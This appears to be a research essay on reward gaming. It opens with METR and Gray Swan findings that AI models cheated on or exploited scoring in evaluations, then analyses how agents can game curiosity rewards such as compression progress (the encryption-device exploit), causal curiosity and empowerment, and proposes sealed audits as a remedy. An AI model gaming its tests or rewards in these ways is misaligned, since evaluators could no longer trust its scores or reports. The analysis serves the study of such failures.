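None of these rules shows how long a task the model could finish without cheating. Scoring a cheating attempt as either a failure or a success relies on an unverified assumption about whether the model could have done the task properly. Dropping the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Even 11.3 hours could be too high, since any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as a success.

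METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

METR was using these tests to measure what a model can achieve by acting, and did not reward the model for passing. A model can evidently carry the habit of gaming over to a test it was never trained on. METR thinks that the wording of the task and the surrounding prompts also affect how often a model cheats. The rate also varies widely between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays results from the testing company Gray Swan, which measured how often models exploited gaps in a scoring system across 25 scenarios.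 The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same test could therefore be easier for one of these models to game than for the other.

In November 2026 METR published new measurements of AI capabilities. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one that required models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and found none useful. Human judging leaves no hidden test file for a model to extract, but it is much slower than an automatic check, and a model rewarded for the judge's approval could search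 for whatever wins that approval.

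## How rewards for prediction and compression are gamed

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a curious agent that he designed in 1990. A neural network predicted what the agent would sense next, and the agent earned a reward in proportion to the network's errors. He hoped that large errors would show where there was something to learn. In the 2008 paper he calls this optimistic, because some errors never shrink no matter how long the network trains.

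Suppose the dog with the barometer can spend each day in one of three ways. It can sit in a cupboard that it already knows to be dark, watch someone toss a coin, or forecast the weather from the barometer. Its average log-loss per day is:

| How the dog spends the day | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting in the dark cupboard | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Watching the coin | 1 bit | 1 bit |
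| Forecasting the weather | 1 bit | 0.68 bits |

A dog rewarded for prediction error should watch the coin forever, because the flips stay unpredictable. If it is rewarded for accuracy instead, it should stay in the cupboard, where nothing unpredictable happens. This holds even after the dog has learned everything the barometer can teach it about the weather, because the best possible forecaster still loses 0.68 bits a day. Neither reward leads the dog to the weather, which is the only one of the three with anything to learn.

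### Noise and dark rooms

Researchers call the attraction to noise the noisy-TV problem, because an agent rewarded for error could watch static on a screen indefinitely. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, explain that prediction error mixes uncertainty that learning can reduce with plain randomness. An agent with a weak predictor can also get stuck on data that isn't random. The digits of π come from a short program, but Schmidhuber points out that a simple statistical learner can't predict the next digit better than by guessing, so an agent that uses one could earn its reward from π as reliably as from static.

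A better learning algorithm would not solve this, because noise-seeking behaviour maximises the reward. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* for a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays blank. In play mode, the display keeps running, with random colours that follow a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

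Viteri and colleagues built an environment in which an agent can either inspect or play, and rewarding surprise leads it to make the worse choice. An agent that inspects gives up only a display of random colours, which it could imitate by tossing coins. An agent that plays can't recover what it would have learned by inspecting, because a long silence is consistent with both a late alarm and no alarm. But when the reward is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to each observation, every optimal policy skips the inspection, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. The first observation earns two bits on average in either mode. After that, an agent that plays earns another bit for each colour, while an agent that inspects sees a blank display and earns nothing. A standard bonus for rarely seen observations leads to the same choice once the scoring period reaches 64 steps. Because the environment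 was designed to expose this problem, the result doesn't show how often the problem arises elsewhere.

Rewarding accuracy has the opposite effect. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent with a camera always stays in the dark, where its inputs soon become completely predictable. Rewarding an intermediate level of surprise would avoid both extremes, but it would not separate what the agent can still learn from what it can't. The barometer would be attractive at 0.68 bits a day, but so would a biased coin that lands heads 82% of the time. The coin also averages 0.68 bits of surprise per toss, even after the agent knows the bias and has nothing more to learn from it.

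### Compression progress

In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the predictor's improvement instead of its errors. In the version he gives in 2008, the agent stores its whole history h of actions and observations, along with a compressor p, a program that can reproduce that history. When learning turns the old compressor into a new one, the reward is

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h),

where C is the number of bits needed. For a thousand days of weather, learning to use the barometer cuts C from 1,000 bits to about 680. The dog earns about 320 bits in total, minus any extra bits needed to write down the better model. Then the reward stops, and the dog has a reason to look elsewhere. It never earns anything from the fair coin or the familiar cupboard.

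Schmidhuber says both compressors must be tested on the same history. Otherwise the dog could seem to improve just by walking from the window to the cupboard, where any model does well. He calls an unusually large improvement in compression a discovery. His example is Newton's law of gravity, which takes a few symbols to write and shortens the record of every falling apple. Improvement in compression is a much better reward for discovery than error or accuracy, and it fits the weakest standard for real structure, which is that a pattern shortens a description.

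### The encryption device

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He proposed that an AI should aim to compress its sensory data better and better, and suggested that this would lead it to do science and make art. During the questions, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, objected that there was an easier way to satisfy that goal. The AI could build a device that encrypts very regular data and then reveals the key. With some illustrative numbers, it would work like this:

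1. The device picks a 256-bit key at random and hides it from the agent.
2. It encrypts a million zeros with that key. The result looks like a million coin tosses.
3. The agent records the result. No practical compressor can shorten it, so the compressed history grows by a million bits.
4. The device displays the key. The agent can now replace the record with "a million zeros, encrypted with this key", which takes 256 bits plus a short description of the cipher.
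5. The device picks a new key and starts again.

Each cycle earns the agent almost a million bits, over 3,000 times what the dog earned from nearly three years of weather. The agent may learn how the cipher works during the first cycle, but after that it learns only random keys. The device has to pick the keys itself, because if the agent picked them, they would already be in its history and it could compress the output immediately.

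The device combines the coin and the cupboard. Its output is unpredictable until the key appears, and then becomes trivially predictable. Schmidhuber's reward gives nothing for either of these alone, but it rewards the change from one to the other. The calculation is correct, since the history really does become a million bits shorter. It's still gaming, because the designer wanted the agent to find out how the world works, and the agent instead created a hidden regularity so that it would be rewarded when the key revealed it.

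*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer sequence that looks random. If it stretches a seed of n bits into 2n bits, a computationally limited agent needs about 2n bits to store the sequence before it sees the seed, but only about n bits afterwards. The agent is rewarded for saving those n bits, so it can make its reward as large as it likes by choosing a larger n.

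Looks shows that the exploit depends on how the designer measures compression. If C counts only the program's length, not its running time, the agent can describe the sequence briefly without the seed by storing the first part of the sequence and an instruction to try every seed until one matches. Seeing the seed then doesn't shorten the description. Schmidhuber also considers a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length. Looks estimates that learning the seed reduces this measure by only about log n bits. That seems too low, because the stored part must be about n bits long to single out one of 2ⁿ seeds, and searching through the seeds adds about n more. The total therefore still falls from about 2n to n when the seed appears.

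Schmidhuber intended the reward for agents with limited computing power. Only these agents can exploit it, because they can't try 2ⁿ seeds. To prevent this, Looks suggests weighting progress by the kind of data, so that progress on faces or on the knowledge found in books would count and progress on pseudorandom sequences would not. But the designer would then have to say in advance which findings deserve reward, which a reward for discovery was supposed to avoid. A simpler rule that gives no weight to random-looking data would also exclude the digits of π.

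Whether an agent would be drawn to such a device depends on how it chooses where to look. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that an agent can measure its progress only after making the effort, so it has to guess beforehand. They call an object interesting if the agent can expect further compression progress from it, and ask whether past progress is a good guide to future progress. As an agent puts more computing effort into compressing a string of bits, the shortest description it has found stays the same length for a while, then gets shorter when it finds a new regularity.

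Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, for strings drawn at random from either of two standard distributions, the chance of another drop depends mainly on the number of steps since the last one, and hardly at all on the number or size of earlier drops. The chance roughly halves with each further step without a drop. The steps in this proof correspond to running times far beyond any real computer, but experiments with three simple kinds of universal computer showed the same trend. For a third distribution, which penalises long computations, they prove that there is almost no chance of another drop.

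The practical advice is to return to whatever yielded progress most recently. That seems sensible for natural phenomena, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's objection and could make the problem worse, because a device that reveals a key every minute has always yielded progress within the last minute. The proofs also concern strings drawn at random, while the agent builds its device to produce strings that become more compressible on schedule. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect an experienced agent to consider an object's content as well as its record of progress, for instance by learning that noisy data soon stop yielding any. But the agent would presumably also learn from experience that the device never stops yielding progress.

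### Progress on a sealed audit

A more promising change is to score progress on data that the agent does not control. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, propose using a sealed audit, a fixed evaluation set that the agent can neither choose, alter nor inspect. The agent may train on whatever it likes. If θₜ is its model after step t and E(θₜ) is that model's average loss on the audit, the reward is

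rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ).

The reward is signed, so the agent loses points when its model gets worse. Suppose the audit is a set of weather records, and the dog's loss goes from 1.00 to 0.80, back up to 0.90, then down to 0.68. Its rewards are 0.20, −0.10 and 0.22, which add up to 0.32. That is the first loss minus the last. Every loss in between cancels, because it is subtracted when the model reaches it and added back when the model leaves it. In general,

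r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T).

The total reward is the same for every route between the two models. No forecaster can get below 0.68 bits on these records, a limit Mittal and Gupta call the entropy floor, so the dog cannot earn more than 0.32 bits however long it trains. The floor also limits the reward from noise. A model that initially gives heads a 90% probability loses 1.74 bits per toss of a fair coin. It can earn 0.74 bits by learning that the odds are even, and nothing after that.

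The cancellation is exact only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a discount factor below 1, the total becomes the first loss minus a weighted average of all the later losses. This total still can't exceed the first loss minus the lowest possible loss, and an agent that forgets something in order to relearn it loses more reward than it gains.

Schmidhuber's reward lacks this protection because the history grows between one reward and the next. If the history starts out empty, his rewards add up to the following, leaving aside the length of the initial compressor:

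(bits that each new piece of data needed when it arrived) − (bits that the whole history needs at the end).

The agent can therefore earn more by bringing in data that take many bits to encode at first and few later. The encryption device is nearly ideal for this, because its data take a million bits on arrival and 256 afterwards. A sealed audit admits no new data, so the first term cannot grow.

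A real audit contains a limited number of examples, and a model's average loss on them, Ê, will differ somewhat from its true average E. Suppose the difference is at most Δ for every model the agent could reach. Then

Ê(θ₀) − Ê(θ_T) ≤ [E(θ₀) + Δ] − [E(θ_T) − Δ] = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T) + 2Δ.

The agent's total reward can exceed its true progress by at most 2Δ. Because only the first and last measurements affect the total, this limit is the same after ten steps or a million, as long as Δ covers every model the agent might reach. Mittal and Gupta also verified the central steps of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking program.

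For N models fixed in advance and n audit examples, a standard result in statistics gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ R √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ),

where R is the largest possible loss on one example. In Mittal and Gupta's experiments, R is about 4.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 512 examples, 50 models and 95% confidence, the excess 2Δ comes to at most 0.79 nats. With a million models it is at most 1.20. So the amount an agent can gain from luck grows slowly with the number of tries, whereas fifty tries were enough to ruin the pass-or-fail test with the lamp. Halving the excess takes four times as many examples, and the deviations that Mittal and Gupta measured shrank at about this rate.

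But a large neural network can take on far more than a million forms, and the bound is meaningless if the network can memorise the audit examples. Mittal and Gupta also show that an agent can overfit a small panel of examples just by asking for its score repeatedly.

### How audited progress performed

To test the reward, Mittal and Gupta trained a model on puzzles that involve transforming one grid into another. Twenty-four families of puzzles each had their own learnable rule, and eight more contained only random noise. Over 5,000 steps, a scheduler chose which family to train on and used a reward to learn which to choose more often. They kept the scheduler the same and changed the reward, running each version with 20 random seeds.

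They also tested two well-known curiosity rewards. Random network distillation rewards an agent for inputs on which it cannot yet predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. The intrinsic curiosity module rewards errors in predicting features that help the agent work out which action it took.

| How the scheduler chose | Share of training spent on noise | Accuracy on active grid cells |
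|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 50.4% | 0.338 |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 17.9% | 0.347 |
| Random network distillation | 25.1% | 0.371 |
| Uniformly at random | 25.0% | 0.376 |
| Progress on the sealed audit | 21.9% | 0.387 |
| Learnable families only | 0% | 0.391 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error spent half of its training on noise, although only eight of the 32 families were noise. Rewarding audited progress cut that share to 21.9%, only slightly less than with random choice. Some of that 21.9% may be due to the scheduler, which always makes some of its choices at random. The intrinsic curiosity module spent even less time on noise and still ended with the second-lowest accuracy, so avoiding noise is not enough to make an agent learn well.

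Audited progress had the best accuracy of any reward, but it beat random choice by just 0.011, a lead that Mittal and Gupta acknowledge is narrow. There was little to gain, since even a scheduler that never chose noise beat random choice by only 0.015. The comparison also somewhat favours audited progress, because its reward came from the same kind of sealed data as the final accuracy scores. The table is stronger evidence that prediction error is a bad reward than that audited progress is a good one.

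Two further experiments show how much depends on the details of the reward. In the first, Mittal and Gupta clipped the reward, replacing every negative value with zero. The dog whose loss went from 1.00 to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.68 would then earn 0.42 instead of 0.32, and it could keep earning forever by forgetting and relearning the same thing. When Mittal and Gupta moved a model back and forth between states, its clipped rewards added up to 1.417. With the negative rewards included, the total was −0.072, so the model finished slightly worse than it started.

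In the second, they scored progress on the agent's own stream of training data instead of the audit. The totals were between 29 and 30, about 40 times the 0.72 to 0.74 measured on the sealed audit. The gap was about as large with the stream's deliberate bias set to 0 as with it set to 0.5, so bias doesn't explain most of it. A likelier explanation is that each training step reduces the loss on the examples the model has just seen, and the score doesn't subtract what the model later forgets. An agent can therefore collect a large reward from its own stream without deliberately biasing it. With the bias set to 1, progress on the audit became slightly negative.

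### Would a sealed audit stop the encryption device?

None of these experiments included an agent that could build things, so the answer has to come from the theorem. If the audit consists of weather records made before the agent started, the agent gains no reward from the device, because knowing the key to a million encrypted zeros does not improve a weather forecast. Even if the audit contained some encrypted data, the agent could be rewarded only once for learning the key, and the device could not add more.

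This depends on the audit staying fixed. If the designers instead tested the model each evening on fresh pictures from cameras around the laboratory, to reflect changes in the agent's world, the agent could put encryption devices in front of the cameras. It could then improve its predictions of the pictures by switching from encrypted noise to plain zeros, or by displaying the keys, and it could earn more reward with each new device. The agent would again be choosing the data used to score its reward. Mittal and Gupta's theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent's actions don't affect the sealed audit.

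A sealed audit can reward only discoveries relevant to its data, so an agent that discovers magnetism gets no reward from an audit made up of weather records. The designers therefore have to decide beforehand what the audit will cover, which brings back part of the problem of listing discoveries in advance. Collecting varied data is still easier than naming every regularity in them. The reward is also no longer intrinsic by Belikov's definition, because the designers compute it from data the agent never sees. Mittal and Gupta state that their result does not certify that the audit captures everything its users care about.

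### What an audit of passive records misses

An agent can make real progress on the audit without discovering anything. Suppose a forecaster gives sun a probability of 99% after every high reading, when the right figure is 82%. It loses an average of 1.21 bits on each of those days. Lowering its forecast to 82% would cut the loss to 0.68 bits and gain it a reward of 0.53 bits, but it would still predict sun on the same days. Mittal and Gupta confirmed that log-loss can change while accuracy stays the same by rescaling their model's confidence. The better-calibrated forecast is useful, but it involves no new knowledge of what causes the weather.

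An audit of passive records also can't distinguish cause from effect, however large or closely guarded it is, because the weather-first and barometer-first models fit such records equally well. An agent that starts with equal probability on all four combinations of weather and barometer reading earns 0.32 bits for moving to either model. It earns nothing for switching from the wrong model to the right one.

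However, the records need not be passive, because the cancellation works for any fixed set of questions. The designers could force the needle to "high" on some days, write down the weather, and seal those results in the audit too. An agent that switched to the right model would then gain 0.38 bits per forced day, the amount by which the two models differ.

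## What rewards for intervention actually pay for

An audit with forced days rewards an agent for predicting the results of interventions that the audit's designers chose. An agent can also choose its own interventions, but most attempts to reward this base the reward on what the actions bring about rather than on what the agent predicted. The reward may depend on how clear the results are, how much control the agent has, or how much its view of causes has changed. An agent can earn any of these rewards without learning much, though the method differs for each.

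### Experiments that sort blocks

Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Curiosity*, trained a simulated three-fingered robot on blocks that differed in mass, size and shape. The robot could observe a block's position and orientation, but nobody told it which blocks were heavy, large or round. Its intrinsic reward, causal curiosity, favours action sequences whose outcomes fall into clearly separate groups. Training works like this:

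1. The robot picks a sequence of six motor commands and applies the same sequence to every block, starting afresh each time.
2. A clustering program splits the paths of the blocks into two groups.
3. The robot earns more if the groups are far apart and the paths within each group are alike.
4. It tries 30 sequences per round and bases the next round on the best three. This goes on for ten rounds.
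5. It then takes each group separately and looks for a new sequence that splits that group in two.

Suppose three of five blocks are light and two are heavy. A firm lift raises the light ones by 10 centimetres and leaves the heavy ones on the floor. If we measure only the final height, the robot earns

gap − spread of group 1 − spread of group 2 = 10 − 0 − 0 = 10.

The gap is the shortest distance between outcomes in different groups, and each spread is the longest distance between outcomes in the same group. If the robot pushes five blocks and they slide 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 centimetres, putting the first two in one group and the rest in the other gives a gap of 1 and spreads of 1 and 2. Subtracting both spreads from the gap gives 1 − 1 − 2 = −2. The real method compares whole paths instead of final positions.

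This reward measures the description length of experimental outcomes. Given the two typical heights, one bit per block is enough to record the result of the lift. The pushes take more bits, because most blocks also need a correction. Sontakke and colleagues reason that each independent cause adds information to an outcome, so an outcome with a short description probably has few causes. Whether a well-gripped block leaves the floor depends only on its mass, while how far a pushed block slides also depends on its shape and the friction with the floor.

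Description length alone would bring back the dark-room problem. If the robot never touches the blocks, all five outcomes are identical and need no corrections either. The formula that Sontakke and colleagues used in practice avoids this by requiring a gap, so doing nothing scores 0. But the gap also grows with the size of the movements, so the robot can raise its score by throwing the light blocks higher, even though it learns nothing new about their mass.

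After the first split, the robot would ideally hold mass constant while it studied size. It can't change a block's mass, so it picks out blocks that it believes to be equally heavy. That is closer to observing than to intervening, and if the first experiment sorted some blocks wrongly, those errors carry over into later experiments. The number of experiments also grows quickly with the number of factors. Three factors take 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments, and ten would take 1,023. Sontakke and colleagues accept this, but reply that human experimenters who vary one factor at a time have the same problem. After training, a new block needs only one experiment per factor.

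### What the robot learned

The robot learned easily recognisable experiments. It grasped and lifted blocks to separate heavy from light, in some runs using a wall for support, and it separated spheres from cubes with a gentle push that made the spheres roll. Sontakke and colleagues also trained four simulated walking bodies, with masses from half to one and a half times the default. One learned to hop, another to do a front flip, and a third to rear up on its hind legs. Calling these movements tests of body mass is the researchers' interpretation, though mass was the property they had varied.

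On average, the robot learned such a skill in about 2.5 times fewer training steps than a planner that learned similar behaviour from a task reward. After some further training on the task, it matched the planner's final performance. Giving the robot the curiosity and task rewards together worked less well. The task was to lift every block, but the robot could earn the curiosity reward only if some blocks stayed on the floor.

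The experiment the robot learned also depended on what it could observe. When Sontakke and colleagues gave it only a block's height, it learned to lift. When they gave it only the block's position along one horizontal axis, it learned to push in that direction, and again it sorted the blocks by mass. Both experiments work when friction is the same for every block. On a floor with icy patches, a light block on a rough patch might slide no further than a heavy block on ice, so the push would no longer measure mass. The robot could not discover this because its designers varied at most three factors and held friction and gravity constant.

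To test transfer, Sontakke and colleagues gave a new policy the results of the robot's experiments and trained it to move a block to a target position and orientation. The training blocks weighed 0.1 to 0.5 kg, and the test blocks 0.7 and 0.75 kg. The two baselines, which didn't receive the results, were a "generalist" trained on the same blocks as the new policy and a "specialist" trained only on the test blocks. Without any training on the test blocks, the new policy did significantly better than both baselines, and its lead over the generalist grew when the blocks varied in size as well as mass.

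The extra information was small, only one bit when mass alone varied, and presumably both test blocks counted as heavy. The result shows that it helps to know whether a block is heavy before moving it, but not that the robot had learned how weight depends on mass. The baselines also couldn't test a block first, so the comparison can't separate the value of causal curiosity from the value of testing a block in some other way.

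### Clean groups with the wrong blocks in them

Two neat groups aren't necessarily the right two groups. Arana-Catania and Guo (2025), in *Parameter Estimation using Reinforcement Learning Causal Curiosity*, re-examined the method in the same simulator with harder cases. They found that they needed a second score to measure whether the robot had sorted the blocks correctly, and they added it to the reward:

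R = F1 + 0.1 × clustering score.

F1 is a standard measure of classification that penalizes both the heavy blocks the robot misses and the light ones it calls heavy. It is 1 when every block is in the right group. Computing it requires the true label of each block, heavy or light, so the reward is no longer intrinsic.

Each experiment used 20 versions of the simulated world, half with some factor set in a low range and half with it set in a high range. The factors were mass, size, gravity, lateral friction (which resists sliding) and spinning friction (which resists turning on the spot). Arana-Catania and Guo used the original planner and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When only one factor varied and the gap between the ranges was as wide as each range, both methods sorted every case correctly.

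The robot could separate blocks of 10.0 to 10.2 grams from blocks of 10.4 to 10.7 grams. A real hand and camera probably couldn't repeat an action so precisely, so this result may depend heavily on the simulator. Wide ranges with a narrow gap between them were harder to separate. When the gap shrank to about 4% of the width of a range, the clustering scores fell by about a quarter, but eight of the ten F1 scores stayed at 1.00, and the other two were 0.90 and 0.95.

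The method failed more seriously when a second factor varied at random. Of the 18 pairs of factors that Arana-Catania and Guo tried, the original planner sorted every case correctly for ten and PPO for eleven. Some of the original planner's results were:

| Factor to identify | Factor that also varied | Clustering score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Mass | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Lateral friction | Size | 0.64 | 1.00 |
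| Gravity | Size | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Spinning friction | Gravity | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Spinning friction | Size | 0.70 | 0.55 |

An F1 of 0.55 is hardly better than guessing, yet the groups in that experiment were cleaner than those in the experiment where the robot sorted every block correctly by lateral friction. With PPO, the F1 for spinning friction was again 0.55 when size varied, and the clustering score was even higher, at 0.77. The robot may have sorted the blocks by size, which would produce clean groups that match spinning friction only by chance, but we can't confirm this from the scores alone.

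If so, the original method might still count the split as a discovery, since size is a real property of the blocks, and look for friction at the next level. But the robot wouldn't know which property it had found. Even when it was rewarded for correct answers, the robot sometimes failed to find a suitable experiment, though spinning friction may be hard to measure with six movements. Since every run included the true labels in its reward, these results can't show how often clustering alone would have misled the robot.

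Arana-Catania and Guo also let gravity influence the two kinds of friction, which makes it a confounder, or common cause, of both. Seven of the eight F1 scores were 1.00 and the other was 0.95, but these scores measure only whether the robot identified the values of the factors. Identifying gravity as the cause would require applying a separate causal discovery method to the results. If the factors tend to rise and fall together, an experiment that responds to one of them can also help sort cases by another. The paper's discussion gives the example of a car that takes a long time to stop. The car may have worn brakes or be on a slippery road, and the stopping distance alone won't tell you which.

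### Empowerment

Causal curiosity rewards an agent for telling situations apart. Empowerment rewards it for being in a situation where its own actions make a difference. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, use the standard definition. In state s, with action A and next state S′, empowerment is the largest value that

I(S′; A | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

can take, over all ways of choosing actions at random. The first term is the uncertainty about what will happen next, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. Random results add equally to both terms and cancel out, so static on a television gives the agent nothing.

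Mantiuk and colleagues tested this reward on a grid with ordinary floor, slippery ice and deadly lava. The agent could step forward, turn left or turn right. On ordinary floor these actions have three different results, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of empowerment. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for information gain, the expected reduction in its uncertainty, explored the most but often slid into the lava.

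The definition helps explain why the first agent stayed put. Its model initially treated every result as equally likely after every action, so it expected no control in places it had never visited. At the starting point it soon learned what its three actions did. Even facing a wall, where stepping forward changes nothing, it could choose between three distinguishable results, which amounts to 1.58 bits of control. It had no reason to leave for places where it estimated zero. Adding the two rewards together balanced exploring and staying alive better. A second agent, which learned its own representation of the grid from images, did explore its first room when rewarded for empowerment, but didn't get past the exit.

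Yiu and colleagues are more optimistic about empowerment. They argue that an agent with an accurate causal model will necessarily gain empowerment, and that gaining empowerment will in turn lead to a more accurate model, because causal relations, as interventionists define them, are very close to reliable links between actions and results. The first half of the claim is plausible for anything within the agent's reach. A child who learns that a stick moves whatever it touches can use it to fetch a toy.

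The second half seems too strong. Yiu and colleagues concede that an agent can gain empowerment by changing the world instead of learning about it. In the barometer example, the dog controls the reading but not the weather, so a reward for empowerment would favour the button over the link between pressure and sun. An agent rewarded only for increases in empowerment would eventually stop playing with a switch with sixteen positions, but it could then earn another bit by building one with 32. Rewarding control may also be dangerous in a world with people.

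Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain Through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, try to tie empowerment more closely to causal knowledge. Their agent learns a dense model, which uses every variable to predict every other, and a causal model, which has a mask that removes links that appear irrelevant. The agent explores where its empowerment is higher under the causal model than under the dense one, then uses the new data to correct the mask. Cao and colleagues report that their method discovers causal structure more accurately than other causal methods of the same kind.

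In practice, Cao and colleagues train the exploring policy on only one part of this difference: how far the two models' predictions disagree. The models may disagree because the mask has wrongly removed a real link, so an agent could earn the reward from its own mistake, at least until the new data corrected it. They are aware that an agent can rely too heavily on the structure it has learned. When they later train it on a task, they add a curiosity reward for situations that the dense model predicts better than the causal one.

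### Measured influence

Finding the largest possible mutual information is hard, so some rewards measure the influence of ordinary or random actions instead. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, use

C(s) = I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s), with A chosen uniformly at random,

where S′ⱼ is the next state of one chosen object. Suppose half of a robot arm's possible movements would shift a block by the same amount and the other half would miss it. C is then one bit. If the block is out of reach, C is zero. Because C uses one particular way of choosing actions and empowerment uses the best one, C can never exceed the agent's one-step empowerment over the same object.

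In a simulated pick-and-place task, the measure detected when an arm could affect an object with an average precision of 0.96, compared with 0.77 for a detector based on physical contact. Seitzer and colleagues then rewarded an agent only for its influence over the object. After 2,000 episodes, the agent had learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. Adding the measure as a bonus to a task reward helped an agent reach a 60% success rate four times faster. *CAIMAN* (2025) applies the same measure to robots that have to walk as well as move objects.

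Holding the object is a sensible skill, but it also lets the agent keep collecting reward without learning anything more. C doesn't fall as the agent becomes familiar with the object, so a firm grip gives as much reward on the thousandth step as on the first. The agent doesn't even have to move the object. An arm right next to a block has influence over it whichever action it takes, including moving away, because a different action would have touched the block. Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge that C describes the situation and doesn't identify which particular action was a cause.

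The agent also has to estimate C from a neural network that predicts the object's movements. If the network wrongly predicts that waving the arm will move a distant block, the agent gets a reward for influence it doesn't have. Seitzer and colleagues sometimes had difficulty training their networks to predict how actions affected objects. They also gave the agent the right variables in advance and let it observe the full state of its world, which removes any hidden common cause of its actions and their apparent effects.

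Xu and Triesch (2025), in *From Kicking to Causality*, tested a similar reward in a setting where other forces also move the object. Their simulated infant lies in a crib, and an invisible rope ties one of its limbs to a toy mobile overhead. In real versions of this experiment, infants learn to kick with the tied leg. The simulated infant spends five minutes without the rope, fifteen with it, and five more without it. In the harder version, a random force constantly shakes the mobile.

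Rewarding the infant for how much its view changed worked when the mobile hung still but failed when it shook, because the view then changed no matter what the infant did. Xu and Triesch instead compare the distribution of what the infant sees after a given action, p(h | a), with the distribution of what it sees in general, p(h). The reward is the Wasserstein distance between them, which is roughly the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. The shaking affects both distributions, so it adds little to the distance. With this reward, the infant learned to move the connected limb despite the shaking.

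When Xu and Triesch added a reward for surprise, the infant also moved more vigorously for a while after they removed the rope. Real infants do this too, and some psychologists take it as a sign that they have a causal model of their actions. But behaviour of this kind is weak evidence for such a model. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020), a survey, describes a simulated "babybot" that had no causal model but reproduced infant behaviour that researchers had interpreted as a sense of agency.

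The probability p(h | a) can also differ from p(h | do(a)). Imagine an infant that kicks whenever it sees the mobile begin to swing in a draught. Kicks and swinging would go together even with no rope, so p(h | a) would differ from p(h), and the infant would earn a reward just for kicking when the mobile swings. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the barometer makes the same mistake. The model can avoid it by taking account of what the infant saw before it kicked, or the infant can choose some kicks at random. Seitzer and colleagues do both by holding the state fixed and averaging over random actions.

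### Changes in a causal model

A designer could also skip the effects of actions and reward changes in the agent's causal model itself. Annabi's reward for changing the probabilities of causal links was of this type. Aoun Durand, Joffily and Khamassi (2024), in *Incentivizing Exploration With Causal Curiosity as Intrinsic Motivation*, have their agent draw a new causal graph after every step, using a standard algorithm that tests which variables are statistically independent. If the graph changes from G to G′, the agent's intrinsic reward is

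r = d(G, G′),

the number of links that differ. The agent weighs this against its task reward and pays less attention to it as training goes on.

In a simulated game of blackjack, the agent lost about 14% of its stake per game on average, compared with 16% for a standard learner and 40% for random play. The difference from the standard learner is statistically significant but small, and it doesn't show whether the graph was right. In a second test with three variables and linear equations, the distance between successive graphs fell towards zero. Aoun Durand and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had learned the structure. But a wrong graph can also stop changing, for instance if the agent stops trying anything new.

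An agent can earn this reward from pure noise. Suppose it watches ten independent coins. They form 45 pairs, and a test with a 5% error rate will wrongly link about two of those pairs at any time. As the agent records more tosses, some false links disappear and others appear. Each change earns a reward, although the agent is learning nothing. The changes become rarer as the record grows, but the agent can make them frequent again by switching to new coins. Aoun Durand and colleagues argue that the reward will eventually fade, but their argument assumes that the independence tests are always correct, so it doesn't cover this case.

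The cause is the same as with the clipped reward for compression progress. A distance is never negative, so an agent that adds a false link and then removes it gets paid twice and ends where it began. If G* is the true graph, the designer could use a signed reward instead:

r = d(G, G*) − d(G′, G*).

As with signed progress on the sealed audit, the steps in between would cancel, leaving an undiscounted total equal to the number of errors in the first graph minus the number in the last. The coins would therefore earn the agent nothing in the long run. This scheme would directly reward recovering the right graph, but a designer can only compute the reward for a system whose causal graph is already known, and the agent was supposed to investigate systems that nobody understands yet.

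## Does success under intervention require a causal model?

A designer who doesn't know a system's causal graph can't reward an agent for recovering it. But the designer can intervene on the system, see how well the agent copes, and reward that, in the hope that only an agent with a roughly correct graph will cope well. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Some causal models fit passive observations equally well but make different predictions about interventions.
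2. Enough varied interventions rule out every model except the true one.
3. An agent that does well under enough varied interventions must have learned an approximately correct causal model.

Researchers have proved a version of each premise, but the proofs depend on conditions that a real test may not meet.

### One pair of variables

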